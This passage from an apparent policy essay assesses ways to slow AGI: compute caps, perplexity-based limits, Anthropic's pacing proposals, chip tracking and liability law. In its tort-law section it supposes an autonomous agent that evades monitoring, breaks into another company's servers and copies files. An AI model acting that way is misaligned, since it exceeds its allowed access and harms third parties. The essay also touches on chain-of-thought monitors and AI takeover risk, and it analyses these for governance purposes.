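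Governor Gavin Newsom gave a reason much like Hooker's when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to audits. Newsom objected that it selected models by cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people would use a system in high-risk settings.

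The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions. Newsom was right about small models, but that is a reason to write another rule for them. The bill also partly addressed the risk of its compute figure going out of date, since a state agency could have changed it from 2027. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder transparency law that again uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He evidently accepted a compute threshold when it carried lighter duties.

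### Lowering the cap and restricting research

The most direct remedy is to let an agency lower the cap. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, an executive council led by the United States and China could change the limits after they took effect. Only a small number of countries would have to consent, so that the council could act quickly.

To hold capability steady, the council would have to divide the cap by g every year. If gains are threefold a year, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would fall in 4.2 years to 10<sup>22</sup>, the level where monitoring begins in the draft. After five years it would be about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement lets anyone keep outside a monitored building, can perform in three days. If gains are sixteenfold a year, the cap would reach 10<sup>22</sup> in twenty months.

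The council would also have to guess g. Researchers measure it after the fact, and their estimates run from about threefold to sixtyfold. A company that discovered a much better method would have a strong reason to hide it if revealing it meant a lower cap.

For this reason Scher and colleagues want to slow the discoveries themselves. Their proposed agreement would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including some work on training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. In the formula, the research ban would lower g. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, the time before a model like Grok 4 fitted under the cap would grow from 5.7 years to about 24. The 1.3 is an illustration, since nobody knows how well such a ban would work.

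A research ban would do much of its harm to open science. *The role of compute thresholds* claims that compute limits have the advantage of leaving universities, small companies and individual researchers alone. A research ban would lose that advantage, because it could apply to a graduate student with a few chips and could make publishing an idea an offence. The same algorithms may be useful for predicting protein shapes or for studying how to make AI safer, so officials would have to decide which papers were dangerous before anyone knew what they would lead to. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a new algorithm, unlike a large training run, can't be detected by its electricity use.

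Scher and colleagues call the restrictions narrow but acknowledge that the agreement as a whole would sacrifice useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies these drawbacks. Their combination of a low cap and a research ban is by far the most intrusive proposal here, but it could plausibly stop AGI for as long as both held, which a fixed cap alone could not do.

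### OpenAI's limit on capability

In the autumn of 2026, after safety incidents led companies to pause some of their own training, the industry began to propose limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the compute used to train it. His measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token of a test passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position i, then over N tokens

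log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln(p<sub>1</sub>) + ln(p<sub>2</sub>) + … + ln(p<sub>N</sub>)].

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. For example, a model that assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.77 and a perplexity of 2.15. On average, its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

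The OpenAI scores that Free Press Journal reports fell as new abilities appeared. The perplexities in the table follow from the logs, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
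| 0.76 | 2.14 | A run of answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities expected, but unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not give a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

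OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a later essay. According to Anews, they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The limits could move as safeguards improved. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked other developers to promise the same.

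Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit does not weaken as pre-training methods improve. A model that scores 0.70 is treated the same under the limit even if it took a tenth of the usual compute to train. The developer can also watch the score during a run and stop before crossing the limit.

However, perplexity does not reflect anything that happens after pre-training. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to GPT-5.2. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years. thezvi adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

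Differences in how models split text into tokens cause a larger problem when regulators compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logs of the probabilities they assign to it add up to 100 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores per token are 1.00 and 0.77. A regulator could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but the companies would still have to use the same test text, and each trains on a different mixture of data.

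Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects small improvements in the score near this minimum to bring larger jumps in ability, which would make it hard to set a limit safely.

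This test would be easier to cheat on than an ordinary one. Companies usually want their models to score well, but a company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. The company might train the model without the kind of writing that the test contains. Regulators would need the "other measurements" to catch this.

As proposed, these limits would at most slow the development of AGI. They are voluntary, they have no numerical values yet, and developers could exceed each one once monitoring improved. Even a binding limit on perplexity would leave reinforcement learning and inference unrestricted, and either might be enough to reach AGI from a permitted base model.

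### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation. In September 2026 he had argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

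- Developers assess the risks before starting to train a leading model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
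- After a large advance, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and a regulator can extend the wait.
- Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. It does this by setting a minimum time between generations. If each new model can't be used to help build the next for 90 days, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI works. With a 60-day wait, the maximum is six.

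Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days for now, which would permit 26 generations a year. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small and assumes, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations to get from the start of self-improvement to dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter, because the waiting period doesn't stop the company from using its previous model for the same research.

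The power to block training could be much stronger than the wait. A regulator who refused to approve any system close to AGI would in effect ban AGI. Whether that happens depends on the standards and who applies them, and Amodei does not intend a ban. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports much of the outline but doubts that the tests and risk reports would have enough force. He adds that the evaluators already working inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised.

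Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Either kind of American law would face the same difficulty abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei would respond by keeping export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it.

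### A limit on the share of compute used for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that any plan to slow AI must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. They propose reducing the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, which includes experiments with algorithms and data as well as training. This would restrict some of the research that weakens an ordinary cap.

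In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After reallocation, capabilities research gets about 19% and serving customers gets 51%, while safety research and filters against misuse also get larger shares. Because the chips stay in use and keep earning money, companies should find the plan easier to accept than a shutdown.

The plan depends on companies reporting their computing use honestly. Each company would log every job on its chips, noting who ran it, on which hardware and for how long. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. The full version on the proposal's website suggests that each report also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classed as capabilities work.

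Sorting the jobs is the hardest part. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit they cannot define the boundary precisely. A company might mislabel a project or move it to chips outside the accounts. They think their basic method would not be reliable if companies did this, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

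Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by one year. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities from 64% to 15% divides that compute by 4.3. If a company's total compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has, its capabilities compute would return to the old level after about a year. Slower growth would lengthen the delay, but a cap on the share cannot stop total compute from rising.

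Larsen and Dean say that a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they do not present this as a way to stop AGI. They say governments should use the delay to set up something more durable, and they recommend two plans for this, one of which is MIRI's international agreement.

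## Controlling AI chips to enforce a cap

Larsen and Dean's plan starts with each company logging its own computing, which would not stop a developer determined to cheat. To enforce a cap, officials need something they can find and count. AI chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set without leaving much trace. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025 and draws 700 watts. Few companies can make such chips, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of them.

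Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored building, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure nobody uses the monitored chips for a forbidden run. They compared eight proposals, which concentrate on the monitored chips, but they expect enforcement to fail first at finding the hidden ones.

### The supply chain

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. To print the circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits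 beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package, which no other company does on a comparable scale. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers.

The claim that few firms make AI chips therefore holds up well through the packaging stage. Inspectors could count new AI chips at a few plants and distinguish them from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Control is looser once the chips are installed in servers and passed to distributors. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

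China is the main exception, because it is building a supply chain of its own and already produces some notable AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible today to track every new chip. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that matter. They assess only the technology, not the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which would be severe for a government trying to close TSMC's most valuable production lines.

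### How small a cluster matters

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a monitored facility. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be just within the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because their cap is only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s need about a week for every 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so a secret project that stayed within the limit would take about a hundred weeks to reach the cap.

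The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and to Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup>. The last column applies when nobody is trying to hide the building.

| H100s | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
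| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Usually visible to satellites |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Easy |

If the agreement ignored clusters of up to 1,000 chips, somebody could use one to break the lower cap in under two weeks. A regulator enforcing only the higher cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP could safely ignore clusters of that size, because reaching that cap within a year takes about 32,000 H100s, which draw as much power as a small town.

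Satellites find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. They caution that their 10,000-chip figure is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

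Even the high cap becomes hard to enforce if it has to fall as training methods improve. If officials cut it by two-thirds each year, then after two years a cluster of about 3,600 H100s could exceed it within a year, and the building might no longer be identifiable in satellite images.

### What each mechanism can prove

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Under the draft agreement, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and then update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report it as scrap and then repair it.

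A registry lists only the chips that owners declare, so officials would have to compare it with manufacturers' sales records to find undeclared ones. No worldwide registry exists yet, but Epoch AI has used available information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

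Location checks would show whether a chip is where its owner says. In one version, a server at a known position sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. As long as nobody has stolen the key, the check proves roughly where the chip is, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

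Location tracking is probably the on-chip mechanism closest to wide use. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that at the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for American government audits. Scher and colleagues think tracking through firmware, the software built into a chip, would work well against smugglers but not against a determined state. Owners of existing chips could also refuse to install the firmware.

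A list of permitted connections would limit how many chips can work together by letting each chip exchange data at high speed only with a few named others. Al Ramiah and colleagues include this among their controls as a "fixed set". Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so a small fixed group could serve customers but add little to a very large training run. The limit wouldn't show what the chips are being used for, and it would fail if developers found ways to train with much less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some controls that require hardware changes are not ready. Inspectors could impose a cruder version now by allowing only slow network cables between chips. With 2025 algorithms, this would still permit inference but effectively prevent large-scale training.

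Metered licences limit the amount of computation directly. Each chip would need a signed licence for a set number of operations and would stop once it had used them up. If a regulator gave 1,000 chips 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each, their total could not exceed 10<sup>24</sup>. At the speeds in the table, the licences would last about 12 days. Before renewing the licences, the regulator would still need to know what the chips had been doing, because a second batch would double the total. Three of the eight proposals include this kind of licensing, but it is still only a design and would need firmware that the owner can't alter.

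Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show how it made a particular model. During the run, the developer would save copies of the model's weights and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each, so that it could not change the copies later. The inspector would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training, starting each from one saved copy and checking that the result matched the next. If 5% of the parts were false, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.05.

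Such a proof can confirm that the declared run produced the declared model. It can't show that the developer didn't train another model on other chips, so it needs a complete registry as well. Researchers have published protocols that would also protect the developer's secrets. Aguirre's plan and three others include these protocols. Koopmanschap and Barten say the solutions for controlling monitored chips have been proposed but are "not yet finalized".

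Inspection of data centres requires the least new technology, and seven of the eight proposals use it. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator declares. Inspectors already have this kind of access to nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at such sites, and each American commercial nuclear plant has two resident government inspectors.

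Inspectors would find it harder to tell permitted computing from forbidden computing, but they can always have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this option in judging that governments could keep monitored chips under control. Better mechanisms would mainly help governments avoid shutting down useful work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards such controls. Once the controls were developed, governments would still have to retrofit old chips or wait for new ones.

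When states verify each other's compliance, there is the added risk that a government may help to hide the chips. In the draft agreement, the United States and China would each use their own satellites and intelligence agencies to check the other's declarations, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Neither government would be likely to sign without that concession, but it would also make those data centres an obvious place to hide a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how the two countries would satisfy each other that they were complying.

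### Ways round the controls

Chips that companies have already sold are the most immediate difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could exceed the low cap in little more than a day, and one of 100,000 could exceed even the high cap in four months.

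Scher and colleagues reply that a data centre leaves many traces besides its cooling. Anyone who sold the chips, or worked on the building as an electrician or technician, might talk. Governments could also buy chips from owners who would rather not register them. Chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value without new ones.

Smuggling makes the hidden stock larger. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* mentions at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Tracking every chip from the factory would make this trade much harder, but officials would still have to act on what they found. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts the *New York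 Times*' reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American agents investigated for months on suspicion of smuggling. The Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and restricted exports to the company only in November 2026. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

A developer might also spread training over many sites. Nine clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 81 days, if the slow links between them didn't reduce efficiency. The draft agreement would count them as one cluster because they were working together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected. Scher and colleagues therefore also limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster and would restrict research on distributed training. A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is much harder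 to evade this way, since exceeding it in 81 days would take about 9,000 such sites.

As countries develop their own chip industries, controlling AI chips through the present supply chain could become less effective. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would monitor its factories too. If it did not, other countries could withhold manufacturing equipment, which would slow its chipmakers without necessarily stopping them. Secret production is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory able to make leading AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly.

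Other states might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues would deny them chips and manufacturing equipment, while members could keep buying and using chips under supervision. They hope this would persuade most countries to sign. They propose sanctions against those that still tried to build superintelligence and, if sanctions failed, other means of disrupting the work. They note that chips in a few known facilities would be easier to disable. These measures may deter a small country, but they would be far more dangerous to use against a nuclear power. An agreement without China or the United States would have little chance of working.

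Many of these measures would give governments new surveillance powers. Officials would know who owned large amounts of computing power, could inspect training data and would track some researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people far more power than inspectors would have. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards. A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> would require less surveillance because officials could leave small clusters alone.

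### What governments have adopted

No country has adopted a training cap enforced through chips. The main controls in force are American export restrictions, which have covered advanced AI chips for China since 2022. The Trump administration loosened them in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s, to approved Chinese customers. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

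In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Until then, a company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or certain other countries. That is about 758 H100s by Scher and colleagues' conversion. Linked data centres are counted together towards the limit.

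A cluster of 758 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 15 days but would need 42 years for 10<sup>27</sup>. The same limit would be low enough to police Aguirre's cap but much too high to police MIRI's. The limit may also face a legal challenge because, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service.

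The rule also creates some of the records that a registry would need. American companies can receive advanced chips without a licence in five countries where the risk of smuggling is high, but they must report monthly (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Malaysia, one of the five, plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

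The Chip Security Act, a chip-location law, was close to passing in early December. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The same package would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

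The law might not lead to location checks on the chips themselves. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead and give it a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that anyone expecting an inspection could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrived.

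Even strict export controls restrict chips based on who receives them and how powerful they are, while a cap limits how much computation goes into a model, whoever makes it. For example, officials approved 150,000 chips for the Chinese company Tencent. If these were H200s, Tencent could have performed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with them in about 78 days, and the export licence would not have limited the size of its model.

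Export controls are also meant to keep the United States ahead, so they leave American developers free to train models of any size. A cap would need location records and inspections for chips inside the United States, where the leading developers have many of their largest data centres. The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips abroad.

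## Strict liability for general autonomous systems

Aguirre supports liability partly because it doesn't depend on agreement between governments or enforcement by inspectors, as chip controls do. It requires only a victim, a court and a defendant who can pay. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that strong regulation may take too long given the pace of AI. A legislature could decide who pays for harm from AI much sooner, without waiting for detailed technical standards.

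### Who pays for a break-in?

Suppose an AI company runs an autonomous agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company took ordinary care by testing the agent, restricting its network access and having staff monitor it. The agent still finds a flaw nobody knew about, breaks into another company's servers and copies files. The victim spends $5 million on investigation and repairs. Whether the victim can recover that money depends on tort law, the rules under which people sue those who harm them.

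The usual rule in the United States is negligence. The victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. If round-the-clock monitoring would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of this break-in by ten percentage points, it would have prevented $500,000 of harm on average, so a court might not call the developer careless for doing without it. Here the developer took ordinary care, so the victim bears the whole $5 million loss.

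Product liability makes a company pay when a defective product injures somebody, even if the company was careful. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The victim would therefore have to identify a change to the agent's training or controls that would have prevented the break-in, which in practice comes close to proving negligence. Product liability covers injury and property damage, but usually not purely financial loss. It would not apply if the developer was only testing the agent and had not supplied it to anyone.

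The third doctrine is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of somebody who blasts with dynamite and somebody who keeps a pet tiger. Both must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. American judges often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which sets two conditions:

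- The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- The activity is not in common usage.

An older version of the Restatement lists six factors instead, including how valuable the activity is to the community.

A court could decide either way on whether the agent meets these conditions. The agent escaped even though the developer took reasonable care, which helps the victim's case. Many businesses now run agents, but very few companies train the most powerful ones, so the second condition depends on which activity the judge considers. The "physical harm" requirement is a bigger obstacle, because it covers only injury to a person or damage to land or tangible objects, and copying files causes neither. The victim might therefore recover nothing even if a judge ruled that building such agents is abnormally dangerous.

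Strict liability matters more for AGI than for one break-in because it affects whether a company builds a system at all. Suppose a project would earn $5 billion but cause an average of $8 billion of harm to other people, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions owes nothing and goes ahead. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm would lose $3 billion on average and should abandon the project.

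### Aguirre's scheme

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that the law treat making or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable AI system as abnormally dangerous, rather than leave that classification to judges. Liability would cover any harm from the system or its outputs, so the break-in victim could recover the $5 million if the agent had all three properties.

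The liability would be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any responsible party. If one company trained the agent, another fine-tuned it and a third hosted it, the victim could sue whichever had the most money and leave the three to divide the cost among themselves. Aguirre would exempt end users. The rule could make cloud companies reluctant to host a dangerous model even if its developer was willing to take the risk.

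A developer could return to ordinary negligence law through any one of five safe harbours:

- **Low compute:** The model stays below a threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, so at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s in operation.
- **Weakness:** It performs below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrowness:** It has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks for which its developer designed and trained it, a condition much like the stated purpose that ethics critics want.
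- **Passivity:** It has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Proven safety:** The developer can prove that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show by a risk analysis that the expected harm is negligible.

For every condition except low compute, the developer would need a safety case (a documented argument that the system meets the condition) and approval from an agency or accredited auditor. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. The words "modest modification" also matter because a programmer can often turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to a few tools.

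The compute-based safe harbour is the weakest part of the scheme. To qualify, a developer would need only credible estimates showing that training compute and running speed were below the limits. If better methods let somebody train AGI with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and run it slowly enough, ordinary negligence law would apply despite the system's abilities. Legislators could set a lower threshold, but any fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time.

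Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre adds this because lawsuits take years and probably end in payments too small to matter to large companies. The threat of prison could deter an executive more than a fine on the company, but prosecutors would still have to prove serious fault, and a careful executive whose AGI caused a disaster would not be personally liable.

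Aguirre also wants legislation to specify when a judge may order a halt to training or inference that endangers the public. Such an order, called an injunction, could take effect before any harm occurs.

He hopes these threats would deter companies from building full AGI, but he writes that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk and wants licensing to take over that role. Complying with the regulations would then become the safe harbour.

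### The limits of deterrence

Liability deters a company only as far as the company can pay. If a disaster has probability p and would cause harm H, and the company is worth W, then

expected harm = p × H

expected payment = p × the smaller of H and W.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most its own value, so it expects to pay no more than 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. Its incentive to avoid the disaster is one hundredth of what it should be. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would save the public $10 billion on average but leave the company $900 million worse off, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

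The largest AI companies are now worth more than this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected valuation at more than $1 trillion. For a company worth $1 trillion, the expected payment rises to $1 billion, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm.

A solvent company might also accept the risk if it expected enough profit. If AGI would bring in $50 billion in profit, an owner certain to pay for the full $10 billion of expected harm would still keep $40 billion. Aguirre's hope that companies would hold back depends on the risk being large compared with the reward, and on the companies believing that it is.

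### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is meant to fix this shortfall. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, introduces him as a law professor who works mainly on climate change. His proposal resembles a carbon tax in that a developer would pay for the risk it imposes on others and decide for itself how to reduce it.

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* finds two main gaps in American law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which a defendant owes on top of compensation, only in limited circumstances, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence. To address the second gap, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes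 a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, if a similar failure could cause a catastrophe. This would make developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

In the example, the company's expected payment is $9.9 billion less than the expected harm. If a near miss has a 20% chance of happening, a court would have to award $49.5 billion in punitive damages after each one, since 20% of $49.5 billion is $9.9 billion. If the chance is only 5%, the award would have to be $198 billion, almost twice what the company is worth. Punitive damages can therefore close the gap for this company only if near misses are at least 9.9% likely, about a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe. If a disaster happened without a near miss first, the company would still pay too little.

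American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, punitive damages of nine times that would be $450 million. A 20% chance of paying that adds $90 million to the company's expected liability, less than a hundredth of the shortfall. The Court has let juries consider harm that a plaintiff narrowly escaped, but it ruled in 2007 that they may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's awards would mostly reflect the risk to such people.

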